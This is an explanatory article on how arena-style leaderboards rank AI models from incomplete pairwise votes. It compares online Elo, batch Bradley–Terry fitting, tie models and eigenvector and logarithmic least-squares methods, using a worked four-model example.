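# Ranking AI models from incomplete head-to-head comparisons: eigenvector methods and Elo-style ratings

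## Votes, missing pairs and the comparison matrix

An arena-style leaderboard ranks AI models by people's votes. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method then turns the votes into a single list with a rating for each model. The best known leaderboard of this kind opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. On 18 November 2026, Text Arena, its leaderboard for everyday chat, had 9,191,536 votes on 422 models (Arena, 2026).

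Ranking from paired comparisons is a much older problem than ranking chatbots, and researchers who study tournaments and those who study decisions have worked on it largely separately. In tournament research, Ernst Zermelo proposed in 1929 that each player has a hidden strength, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formulated the same idea again in 1952. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) recounts this history. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that i beats j is i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. In the 1960s, the physicist Arpad Elo introduced a more practical chess rating, which changes after every game in proportion to the difference between the player's actual and expected scores.

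The research group LMSYS introduced Chatbot Arena in May 2023 with a blog post, *Chatbot Arena*, that gave nine models Elo ratings based on about 4,700 votes. That December the organisers switched to a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all votes at once, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), considered better for statistical estimation. Arena still uses Bradley–Terry, according to its *FAQ*, and the open-source package Arena-Rank does the fitting.

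Matrix rankings come from the study of decision-making. In the 1970s the mathematician Thomas Saaty asked decision-makers to judge their criteria two at a time. Someone choosing a car might hold that safety matters three times as much as price, and price twice as much as comfort. Saaty put these judgements in a square table called a pairwise comparison matrix. From it he computed a priority vector, which is a list of positive weights, one per criterion, whose ratios match the judgements as closely as possible. The entries can also be based on match results. Bozóki, Csató and Temesi (2016), in *An application of incomplete pairwise comparison matrices for ranking top tennis players*, filled a matrix with the results of 25 leading players from four decades, some of whom had never played each other. AI models on a leaderboard are in much the same position, with results for some pairs and none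 for others. The two alternatives to ranking them with a matrix method are the online Elo rating that the arena gave up and the batch Bradley–Terry fit that it now uses.

### How an arena collects votes

The organisers chose paired comparison because it is difficult to make tens of thousands of users apply the same grading scale, as Chiang and colleagues explain, whereas almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. Users ask whatever they like, and if they cannot decide after one exchange, they can keep chatting with both models until they can pick a winner. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Arena excludes votes cast with the names visible from the official rankings. After each vote, the site draws two new models for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

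Not every vote has a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, a tie, or both are bad. LMSYS added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, within days of the first recorded battles. Its average share was 17.1% in the 1.26 million votes that the paper analysed, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Such a vote shows that both answers were poor, but not which model should rank higher. Any method that needs a winner and a loser must either drop these votes and the ties or divide them between the two models by some rule.

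The mix of votes has also changed. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model conversations into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May those votes have counted too, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Users may skip the vote in these battles, and Arena discards the skips, so all the remaining votes are decisive. The newer Agent leaderboard uses votes along with measures of behaviour such as file downloads and retries.

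The platform chooses which models voters compare, and it has never spread the comparisons evenly. At launch, LMSYS used its own guess at the ranking to choose strong match-ups. It then switched to uniform sampling, and added another model near the end of the first week. By early 2024 the site was concentrating votes on pairs of similar quality, where the outcome was least certain. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the current rules. Publicly available models usually have equal chances of selection, but Arena may raise the chances of new and leading ones. At least one model in every battle must be public, so two unreleased models never face each other. Arena may also retire a model from battles if the public can no longer reach it, its maker has a newer version, or several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models.

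Some pairs are bound to be missing because models retire. A model that left the arena in 2024 cannot be compared head-to-head with one that arrived in 2026, yet old models stay on the list and must be placed on the same scale as new ones. Vicuna 13B led the nine models of May 2023, and in November 2026 a model of that name ranked 388th. The 422 models in Text Arena form 88,831 possible pairs. An even spread of the votes would give each pair about 103, but some pairs have a great many votes and others have none.

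### Four models and five matches

A small example shows most of the difficulties with such data. Voters compared four models, A, B, C and D, in five of the six possible pairs, and cast 90 decisive votes on each of those five pairs.

| Pair | Votes | Wins divided by losses |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–30 | 2 |
| B against C | 72–18 | 4 |
| C against A | 60–30 | 2 |
| B against D | 60–30 | 2 |
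| C against D | 72–18 | 4 |
| A against D | none | unknown |

These results form a network called the comparison graph, in which each point is a model and each link joins two models with votes between them. Here the graph has four points and five links, and only the link between A and D is missing. Each link can be weighted by its number of votes, which is 90 for every link.

The votes also form a matrix. Its entry $a_{ij}$ is how many times better model i did than model j, measured here as i's wins over j divided by j's wins over i. A won 60 votes against B and lost 30, so $a_{AB} = 60/30 = 2$ and $a_{BA} = 30/60 = 1/2$. The two entries for every pair are reciprocals, $a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$, so either one determines the other. Each model compared with itself gets a 1. An asterisk marks a missing entry, as in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki,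 2026).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | * |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **C** | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |
| **D** | * | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

Csató and Bozóki call a matrix consistent if its entries multiply correctly along every chain, so that $a_{ik} = a_{ij}a_{jk}$. If A is twice as good as B and B is four times as good as C, then A should be eight times as good as C. The example is far from consistent. If it were consistent, four weights would reproduce every entry exactly, and there would be no need to choose between ranking methods.

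A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the three models form a circular triad. Multiplying along the chain from A through B to C gives 8, while the direct entry is 1/2, a discrepancy by a factor of 16. No ranking can agree with all three results, because whichever model comes top has lost to one of the other two. A matrix can also be inconsistent without a cycle. B beats C, C beats D and B beats D, which gives a clear order, but the distances between the models conflict, because the chain from B through C to D gives 4 × 4 = 16 and the direct entry is only 2.

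The missing pair would do little harm in a consistent matrix, because every chain from A to D would give the same answer. Here the chains disagree badly. Going through B makes A four times as good as D (2 × 2), and going through C makes it twice as good (1/2 × 4). The path from A to B to C to D gives 32, while the path from A to C to B to D gives 1/4, which would put D ahead. Methods for incomplete matrices have to reconcile these figures, and they may do so in different ways.

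Ranking models by their share of votes won can mislead when they face different opponents. B won 162 of its 270 votes (60%), C won 150 of 270 (56%), A won 90 of 180 (50%) and D won 48 of 180 (27%), so C ranks above A. But B and C each collected 90 of their votes against D, the weakest model by this measure, and A was never compared with D. Without D's matches, the shares are 57% for B, 50% for A and 43% for C, so A ranks above C even though the votes between them are the same. This reversal doesn't establish that A is better, because C won their direct match by two to one. A method that corrects for A's harder schedule also needs a rule for how much weight to give that result.

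### Why the graph must be connected

A gap in the matrix is tolerable as long as some chain of comparisons joins the two models. Suppose only two of the five matches had taken place, A against B and C against D. We could still infer from the votes that A is twice as good as B and that C is four times as good as D, but not how A and B compare with C and D. If we multiplied the weights of C and D by ten or a thousand, the weights would fit every known entry just as well, but C and D could move from below A and B to above them.

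Csató and Bozóki report that the two standard ways of computing weights from an incomplete matrix, the eigenvector method and logarithmic least squares, each have a unique solution if and only if the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons joins every model to every other. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a global ranking in the Bradley–Terry model also requires a connected graph. A round-robin tournament meets this condition automatically because everyone plays everyone, but an arena needs models that stay long enough to face both their predecessors and their successors.

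Bradley–Terry ratings also require a condition on the results, not just on the pairings. It can be stated using a graph in which an arrow runs from model i to model j whenever i has won at least one vote against j. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that the best-fitting strengths exist, are finite and are unique exactly when every model can be reached from every other along the arrows, a condition that Han and colleagues restate. If D had lost all 180 of its votes, no arrow would lead away from D. The fit would keep improving as D's strength shrank towards zero, so there would be no best-fitting value. A win ratio of 90 to 0 is also unusable as a matrix entry. In the example, every pair that met has wins in both directions, so the data satisfy both Ford's condition and the simpler one.

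Three links are enough to connect four models, and 421 are enough for the 422 in Text Arena. But a graph with the minimum number of links has only one route between any two models, so no chain of comparisons can contradict another. Its matrix looks perfectly consistent however poor the votes are, and an error in one link affects every comparison that depends on it without being detected. The extra links in the example expose its contradictions, which helps show how far to trust the ranking.

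How well the graph connects two models also affects the accuracy of their ratings. Han and colleagues treat the comparison graph as an electrical network in which each link is a wire that conducts better the more votes it has. Their bound on the error in the estimated gap between two models has two parts. One grows with the electrical resistance between those two models, and the other shrinks as the whole network becomes better connected. For the missing pair, current can flow from A to D through B or through C, along two 90-vote wires in each case. The wire between B and C carries no current because the network is symmetrical. Two wires in series have twice the resistance of one, so two such routes in parallel have the same resistance as a single wire. By this measure, the existing votes connect A and D as well as 90 direct votes would have on their own. The calculation assumes that the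 Bradley–Terry model is true, and under that model A, B and C cannot each be more likely than not to beat the next one around the cycle.

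## Elo ratings one vote at a time, and Bradley–Terry ratings from all votes at once

Online Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same formula for the chance that a model wins a vote. Online Elo updates the two models' ratings after each vote and doesn't use that vote again, while Bradley–Terry uses all the votes together to find the ratings that fit them best.

### The update after one vote

In online Elo, model A's expected score against model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

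$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Models with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. After the vote, A's actual score $S_A$ is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, and its new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

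The factor K caps how far one vote can move a rating. With K = 32, the winner between two equally rated models gains 16 points. A model that leads by 400 points gains only about 3 by winning, while its opponent would gain 29 if it won. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual chess values of K as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) still uses online Elo with K = 32, alongside Bradley–Terry, to rank language models separately for each user.

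The order of the votes affects the final ratings because each expected score depends on the ratings at that moment. Suppose X and Y both start at 1000 with K = 32, and each wins one of two votes between them. If X wins first, it rises to 1016 and Y falls to 984. X now has an expected score of 0.546, so when it loses the second vote it drops 17.5 points, more than the 16 it gained from the first. X finishes near 998.5 and Y near 1001.5. If Y wins first, the final ratings are reversed, so whichever model wins last finishes about 3 points ahead.

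Over a longer run, the order of the votes can shift the ratings by hundreds of points. In the four-model example, A won 60 of its 90 votes against B, and a two-to-one record corresponds to a lead of 120 points. If both models start at 1000 with K = 32 and A's 60 wins all come first, A finishes more than 300 points behind B. If the 30 losses come first, A finishes about 500 points ahead. Votes in an arena arrive in a far more mixed order, but the most recent ones still count most. At this K and this win rate, each new vote between the two models shrinks the influence of the earlier ones by about 8%. The gap between their ratings therefore keeps fluctuating however many votes come in, with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points. A smaller K reduces the fluctuations, but a new model then takes longer to reach its proper level.

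Boubdir and colleagues studied this problem in 2023, when online Elo was spreading from chess to language models. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models, then reshuffled the results up to 10,000 times and recomputed the ratings. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When it won just over half, a single ordering could rank the weaker model first, and a large K made this worse. The researchers recommended averaging over 100 or more orderings, which stabilized the ratings. Human votes showed the same pattern. Online Elo reliably separated two Flan-T5 models with a 64–36 split, but its ratings for two Dolly models with a 51–49 split were volatile until averaged over 100 orderings.

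Averaging ratings over reorderings of the votes removes the effect of order, but not the sampling error in the votes themselves. A model that wins 51% of its matches in the long run will still lose the majority of 1,000 matches in about a quarter of samples, and reshuffling those votes cannot reveal the mistake. Averaging also doesn't remove the influence of K. In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), several language models changed rank between K = 3 and K = 5, and at least two models still had unstable ranks after many reorderings.

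### One vote as a step uphill

The Elo update looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the Bradley–Terry model. If each model's strength is $\gamma = 10^{R/400}$, then $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A + \gamma_B)$ equals the expected score $E_A$, so the two methods make identical predictions from the same ratings. A statistician would judge a set of ratings by its likelihood, which is the probability that those ratings give to the votes actually cast. For a single vote, the logarithm of the likelihood is

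$$\ell = S_A \ln E_A + (1 - S_A)\ln(1 - E_A).$$

When $R_A$ rises slightly, $E_A$ rises at the rate $C E_A(1 - E_A)$, where $C = \ln 10/400$. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_A} = C\left[S_A(1 - E_A) - (1 - S_A)E_A\right] = C(S_A - E_A).$$

Multiplying this slope by K/C gives exactly the Elo update. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, conclude that online Elo is a gradient method that takes one step per vote, with step size K/C. The equivalence depends on the logistic curve in today's formula. Elo's original version used a normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that the original update was not a gradient step for the corresponding model.

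A full search for the best ratings adds up the slopes from all the votes, takes a step, and repeats until the total slope is zero. Online Elo takes a step after every vote, using only that vote's slope. Because K is constant, the steps don't shrink over time, so the ratings keep moving around the best fit without settling on it.

### Fitting all the votes together

The Bradley–Terry fit carries the search through to the end. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes that model i won against model j, the log-likelihood of the whole data set is

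$$\ell(\gamma) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

The formula contains only win counts, so the order of the votes drops out. At the maximum the slope is zero for every model, which gives one equation per model:

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of decisive votes between i and j. The left side is the number of votes that model i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins, given the fitted strengths and the opponents it faced. In the best fit, actual and expected wins are equal for every model, though they may differ greatly for individual pairs.

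Zermelo already had a way to solve these equations in 1929, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* recounts. Start with equal strengths, then repeatedly replace each one with

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}.$$

In the four-model example, the first pass gives strengths of 1.20 for B, 1.11 for C, 1.00 for A and 0.53 for D. Each strength is twice the model's share of votes won, so C is still ahead of A. Later passes account for each model's opponents. C's wins over D count for less as D's strength falls, and A overtakes C on the third pass. Zermelo's procedure can be slow on large data sets, and the survey describes a faster variant that Mark Newman proposed in 2023.

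A model's Elo rating is $400\log_{10}\gamma_i$ plus any constant, since only differences between ratings have meaning. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents that play games, puts the weakest model at 0, while *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1500 as its reference point. To keep new models from shifting everyone else's rating as a leaderboard grows, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* holds the average rating of a set of unchanged baseline models fixed from one update to the next.

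With D at 0, the fit puts B at 188 points, A at 176 and C at 164. It predicts the following results for the votes:

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes expected from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–30 | 43.4–46.6 |
| B against C | 72–18 | 48.2–41.8 |
| C against A | 60–30 | 43.4–46.6 |
| B against D | 60–30 | 67.2–22.8 |
| C against D | 72–18 | 64.8–25.2 |
| A against D | none | A wins 73% |

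The expected votes for each model add up to its actual total (162 for B, for instance), but the fit turns B's 72–18 win over C into a near tie and favours the loser in both of A's matches. All of A's votes came from matches against B and C, and it won exactly half of them, so its rating has to lie exactly halfway between theirs. The resulting order B, A, C contradicts two of the three results in the cycle, while the order B, C, A would contradict only one. Maximum likelihood balances each model's total wins against the strength of its opponents, without counting how many results the order contradicts.

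The small gaps at the top mean little. A leads C by 12 points, but the standard error of that gap is about 29 points, assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds. D's last place is much more certain, since the gap between B and D is nearly six times its standard error.

An unbeaten model violates Ford's condition, so the fit has no finite rating for it. Online Elo would still give it a finite rating, but that rating would depend on K and on how many votes the model had received. A batch fit usually solves the problem by penalizing extreme ratings, which is equivalent to assuming in advance that they are unlikely. The penalty pulls ratings towards a common value, most strongly where data are scarce. In *SocialGym* (2026), a test of language models in social games, ratings for single games are based on 54 to 90 episodes per model and stay closer to the reference value of 1000 than the overall ratings,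 which are based on 1,012 episodes.

### Why the arena changed methods in December 2023

The organisers of Chatbot Arena soon noticed that their online Elo ratings varied considerably. In the blog post announcing the change, Chiang and colleagues describe trying to find a K small enough to keep ratings stable but large enough for new models to climb quickly. They eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders, computed online Elo ratings for each, and summarised the results. This made the scores stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they reflected how much a single run could vary, whereas the published score drew on all 1,000 runs.

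By December the site had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. The organisers gave two reasons why online Elo suited their data less well than it suits chess. They had every vote in one place, so they did not need a method that players around the world could apply separately after each game. Most of the models also did not change over time, so there was no reason to give recent votes more weight than old ones.

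The new ratings were very close to the Elo ratings averaged over many orderings of the votes, and the ranking hardly changed, but the averaging had required running online Elo 1,000 times. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals. The organisers now drew random samples from the votes, refitted the model to each sample and measured how much the ratings varied. The intervals were wider for new models with few votes, as they should be.

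Because the ratings assume that models are static, the leaderboard also had to separate two versions of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, that it had previously combined. Rated separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, so voters would prefer the March version about 57% of the time. The gap may reflect a real preference, or it may reflect differences in when the votes were collected. The organisers had retired the March version when the June one appeared, so it had never faced the models that arrived later, and the voters or their prompts might have changed in the meantime. When the organisers brought the March version back, it still did well over its first 1,000 or so new votes. This makes the change in opponents a less likely explanation, but there were too few votes to be sure.

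A batch fit weights old and new votes equally by default. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, and gave no reason. Online Elo would have gradually reduced the influence of older votes, but it would have done so for every model, including those that had not changed.

Arena's software now calculates confidence intervals for the Bradley–Terry ratings from a formula instead of by resampling. LMArena reported that this and other improvements made the code more than 30 times as fast. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on a leaderboard. The leaderboard now also shows a rank spread based on the confidence intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst possible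 rank also counts the models whose intervals overlap its own. By this rule, A, B and C would each have a spread of 1 to 3, and D would be fourth.

A batch fit can also estimate other influences on the votes along with the ratings. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model conversations in May 2026, it found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added a term to the fit for each bias. Liu and colleagues replace the constant C with an estimate of each voter's reliability, which is close to zero for people who vote at random and negative for those who tend to prefer the weaker model. In simulations with unreliable voters, this cut the inconsistency of the ratings to 30% of its level under online Elo.

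Other projects have followed the arena in fitting ratings to all results at once. *SocialGym* uses Bradley–Terry partly because it had only six episodes per pair of models in each game, too few for online Elo to converge. SciArena, a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, uses a batch fit because online Elo can depend on the order of the votes (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *SciArena*).

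### When updating after every vote makes sense

Elo designed his system for players who improve, age and have bad years, so giving less weight to old games is an advantage. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, point out that maximum likelihood with constant strengths assumes that abilities don't change over the whole period, and that taking one gradient step per game is perhaps the simplest way to follow abilities that do. The update needs only two current ratings and one result, so it takes little computation and anyone can check it by hand. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) describes easy updating as a purpose of the Elo system from the start, and says the system long lacked mathematical rigour as a result.

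In *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024) studied online Elo when players have constant strengths and the Bradley–Terry model is true. They proved that a player's rating, averaged over time after an initial period, comes close to the player's true strength. For many comparison graphs, their error bound matches the best known bounds for batch methods up to logarithmic factors. If the matches connect the players well, the number of matches each player needs grows only slowly with the number of players.

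The theorem concerns the average of many successive ratings, not the latest one, and that average still has a bias that shrinks only if K does. Despite this bias, once the ratings have settled into their long-run pattern, each player's expected share of wins against its usual mix of opponents is correct on average. If it were too low or too high, the updates would keep pushing the rating up or down. The same balance between expected and actual wins defines the Bradley–Terry fit.

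These results make online Elo a reasonable choice for static competitors, but not the better one for an arena. A basic Bradley–Terry fit needs only the win counts for each pair, so even nine million votes reduce to counts for fewer than 90,000 pairs, and sequential updates save little computation. A stronger argument for Elo is that it can track models that change. Chiang and colleagues warned that companies can change a hosted model without notice, and a sequential rating would adapt. But it would also shift when the voters or their prompts changed, even if the models had not. Where competitors do change, there are more refined sequential methods than Elo's. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Glicko, which keeps a measure of uncertainty beside each rating, and TrueSkill, which represents each skill as a bell curve and updates its centre and width after every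 match.

### Ties

In their basic forms, neither method gives ties any probability. Both usually count a tie as half a win for each side. Online Elo sets $S_A$ to 0.5. For a batch fit, Zhao and colleagues duplicate every vote, then count one copy of each tie as a win for the first model and the other as a win for the second. The arena adopted the half-win rule in December 2023.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls their ratings together. Suppose one model wins 40 votes, loses 20 and ties 40. Ignoring the ties gives it a lead of about 120 points, but counting them as half-wins makes its record 60–40 and cuts the lead to about 70. This treats ties as evidence that the models are close, which is reasonable if voters compared the answers carefully but less so if they chose a tie out of indifference.

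The half-win rule also implicitly assumes how common ties are. Szczecinski and Djebbi worked backwards from the Elo update to find a probability model for which half-wins are the correct gradient step. In that model, evenly matched players draw half their games. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes, of which only 20.4% were ties. The half-win rule can still produce a sensible ranking, but the implied model is unsuitable for predicting how often two chatbots will tie.

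Two older statistical models give ties their own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 model assumes that judges cannot tell two competitors apart when the perceived difference is below some threshold. Competitor i beats j with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \nu\gamma_j)$, where $\nu$ is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. The probability of a tie is 1 minus both competitors' chances of winning. At $\nu = 1.5$, equally strong competitors tie 20% of the time. Roger Davidson's 1970 model makes the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie proportional to $\gamma_i$, $\gamma_j$ and $\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}$. Equally strong competitors then tie 20% of the time at $\nu = 0.5$, and $\nu = 2$ gives the model implied by half-wins.

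In Davidson's model, the ratio of two players' strengths equals the ratio of their winning probabilities, whatever the chance of a tie. For a single pair, a 40–20 record therefore implies the same gap with no ties as with a thousand. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) objects that draws are evidence about the two players and should affect the estimated gap between them. Under the half-win rule, draws do affect the gap, perhaps too strongly.

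Both models normally use one value of $\nu$ for all pairs. When Ameli and colleagues fitted them to the Chatbot Arena votes, which covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. Some pairs of chatbots tie much more often than expected from how close their ratings are. A separate tie parameter for every pair would add thousands of unknowns and risk fitting noise. The researchers instead gave each chatbot a short list of numbers and combined the two opponents' lists to get the parameter for their pair. This reduced the errors for ties about a hundredfold, with a similar improvement for wins and losses.

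The effect on the ranking was much smaller. The researchers compared 30 versions of the three models, including Bradley–Terry with half-wins and Bradley–Terry without ties, and found that the rankings were highly correlated. In a closer comparison of 12 versions, the leading chatbots' positions were stable, while those lower down moved more. How a version treated ties also affected the order less than whether it allowed the performances of different chatbots to be correlated.

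## Computing a priority vector when entries are missing

In a consistent matrix, every entry is exactly the ratio of two weights, $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$, and finding the priority vector takes almost no work. The Bradley–Terry model contains the same ratios. Model i's odds against model j, meaning its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, are

$$\frac{\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}{\gamma_j/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)} = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_j}.$$

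The entries in the four-model example and in the tennis matrix of Bozóki and colleagues are observed odds of this kind. Priority weights and Bradley–Terry strengths therefore estimate the same quantities, and both convert into Elo ratings in the same way. An entry of 4 corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points.

Suppose instead that A had beaten B 60–30 and C 72–18; B had beaten C 60–30 and D 72–18; and C had beaten D 60–30. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all five results and imply that A is eight times as good as D. Bradley–Terry, the eigenvector method and logarithmic least squares all return these weights. The methods differ only when the results conflict, as in the actual example.

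### The eigenvector method as a recursion

Saaty's eigenvector method starts from a property of consistent matrices. If $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$, then $a_{ij}w_j = w_i$ for every opponent j. Each comparison therefore yields its own estimate of i's weight, and all the estimates agree. Adding up the n estimates, including the trivial one from comparing i with itself, gives $n w_i$. In an inconsistent matrix the estimates disagree, but Saaty kept the sum and let another number, λ, take the place of n:

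$$w_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j a_{ij}\,w_j$$

*Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2022) sets out this derivation, in which a model's weight is proportional to the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the opponent's weight. A two-to-one record therefore counts for more against a strong opponent than against a weak one.

Under this rule, each weight depends on all the others, so we find the weights by iteration. We start with equal weights, compute the sum for every model, rescale the sums to add up to 1, and repeat until the weights stop changing. In matrix notation, the final weights satisfy $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w} = \lambda\mathbf{w}$, so $\mathbf{w}$ is an eigenvector of $\mathbf{A}$ and λ is its eigenvalue.

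A matrix can have several eigenvectors, but most can't serve as weights because they contain negative or complex numbers. Saaty took the weights from the eigenvector belonging to the largest eigenvalue. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, stated in *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrices in Multi-Criteria Decision Making and Ranking* (Tekile, 2017), a matrix of positive numbers has a single largest real eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is positive and unique apart from its scale. This eigenvalue equals n if the matrix is consistent and exceeds n otherwise, so Saaty also used it to build an index of inconsistency. Rank Centrality also ranks models by an eigenvector, but its matrix contains the probabilities of a random walk.

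### Two eigenvector answers for A and D

The sum for model A has a missing term, $a_{AD}w_D$, because A and D never met. In 1987, Patrick Harker proposed replacing the missing entry by the ratio of the two unknown weights. The missing term then becomes $(w_A/w_D)\,w_D = w_A$, so the gap just adds another copy of A's own weight to the sum. Csató and Bozóki describe the resulting matrix. Every missing entry becomes 0, and every diagonal entry becomes 1 plus the number of gaps in its row:

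$$\mathbf{H} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1/4 & 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/4 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first pass starts from equal weights and ranks C above A. On the third pass A overtakes C, as it did in Zermelo's procedure for the Bradley–Terry fit. The weights settle at 0.295 for A, 0.356 for B, 0.264 for C and 0.085 for D, which makes A 3.46 times as good as D.

Shiraishi, Obata and Daigo introduced a second approach in 1998. It treats the missing entry as an unknown x and chooses the value that minimizes the completed matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of its inconsistency. For the example, the best value is $x = 2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, which gives a largest eigenvalue of 4.856. Harker's ratio of 3.46 gives 4.862, so the two values are almost equally good by this standard.

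With the gap filled, Saaty's ordinary method gives weights of 0.286, 0.359, 0.265 and 0.090. A's weight is 3.18 times D's, although the filled-in entry is 2.83, because the method treats that entry like any other and the final weights fit it only approximately.

### Logarithmic least squares

Logarithmic least squares uses only the known entries. It looks for the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{a_{ij}\ \text{known}} \left[\log a_{ij} - \log\frac{w_i}{w_j}\right]^2.$$

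The logarithms put wins and losses on an equal footing. A ratio of 2 and its reciprocal 1/2 become 1 and –1 in base 2, and a ratio of 4 becomes 2. Writing $y_i = \log_2 w_i$ and setting the slope of the sum to zero gives one equation per model:

$$\sum_{j\ \text{met by}\ i} (y_i - y_j) = \sum_{j\ \text{met by}\ i} \log_2 a_{ij}$$

On the left is the total of i's fitted leads over the opponents it met, and on the right is the total of its observed leads. Bradley–Terry imposes the same kind of balance, but on numbers of wins. For the four models, the equations are

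$$\begin{aligned} 2y_A - y_B - y_C &= 1 - 1 = 0\\ 3y_B - y_A - y_C - y_D &= -1 + 2 + 1 = 2\\ 3y_C - y_A - y_B - y_D &= 1 - 2 + 2 = 1\\ 2y_D - y_B - y_C &= -1 - 2 = -3. \end{aligned}$$

The four right-hand sides add up to zero, so one equation is redundant and we need a convention to fix the scale. We require the log-weights to add up to zero, which gives $y_A + y_C + y_D = -y_B$. The second equation then becomes $4y_B = 2$, and the third likewise becomes $4y_C = 1$. The solution is $y_A = 0.375$, $y_B = 0.5$, $y_C = 0.25$ and $y_D = -1.125$. A's fitted lead over D is 1.5 doublings, which is again a ratio of $2^{1.5} \approx 2.83$.

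If the matrix is complete, an even shorter method is to take the geometric mean of each model's row as its weight. With 2.83 as the missing entry, the product of A's row is $2 \times 1/2 \times 2.83 = 2.83$. The fourth root of this has a base-2 logarithm of 0.375, as before.

| Method | A | B | C | D | B's lead over D in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harker's matrix | 0.295 | 0.356 | 0.264 | 0.085 | 248 |
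| Smallest largest eigenvalue | 0.286 | 0.359 | 0.265 | 0.090 | 240 |
| Logarithmic least squares | 0.298 | 0.324 | 0.273 | 0.105 | 196 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.297 | 0.319 | 0.276 | 0.108 | 188 |

All four methods rank the models B, A, C, D, but the gaps between ratings differ. Least squares puts B's lead over D within 8 points of the Bradley–Terry estimate, while the two eigenvector methods put it 50 to 60 points higher.

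The stretching occurs because the eigenvector method adds the estimates $a_{ij}w_j$, which amounts to using their arithmetic mean, where one large number can outweigh several small ones. In the completed matrix, B's 72–18 result against C contributes $4 \times 0.265 = 1.06$ to B's total of 1.74, or about 61%. Least squares fits this result worse than any other. It sets each weight equal to the geometric mean of the same kind of estimates, which reduces the effect of an extreme ratio.

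### When the fillings differ

The eigenvalue method and least squares both filled the gap with 2.83. Csató, Ágoston and Bozóki (2022) proved in *On the coincidence of optimal completions for small pairwise comparison matrices* that the two methods always fill in the same values for a connected matrix with up to four alternatives, however many entries are missing. The priority weights can still differ, as they do here, because the two methods calculate them differently from the completed matrix.

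With five alternatives, least squares and eigenvalue minimisation can give different values even when only one comparison is missing. In one counterexample, the missing comparison is between the first and fifth alternatives, which are linked by three two-step chains. The chains through the second and fourth alternatives both give 1/12, and the chain through the third gives 5/7. With one gap, the least-squares estimate is the geometric mean of the two-step chains, which is 0.1705. Minimising the largest eigenvalue gives 0.1798. The difference of about 5% is small compared with the disagreement among the chains.

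### Least squares as an average over spanning trees

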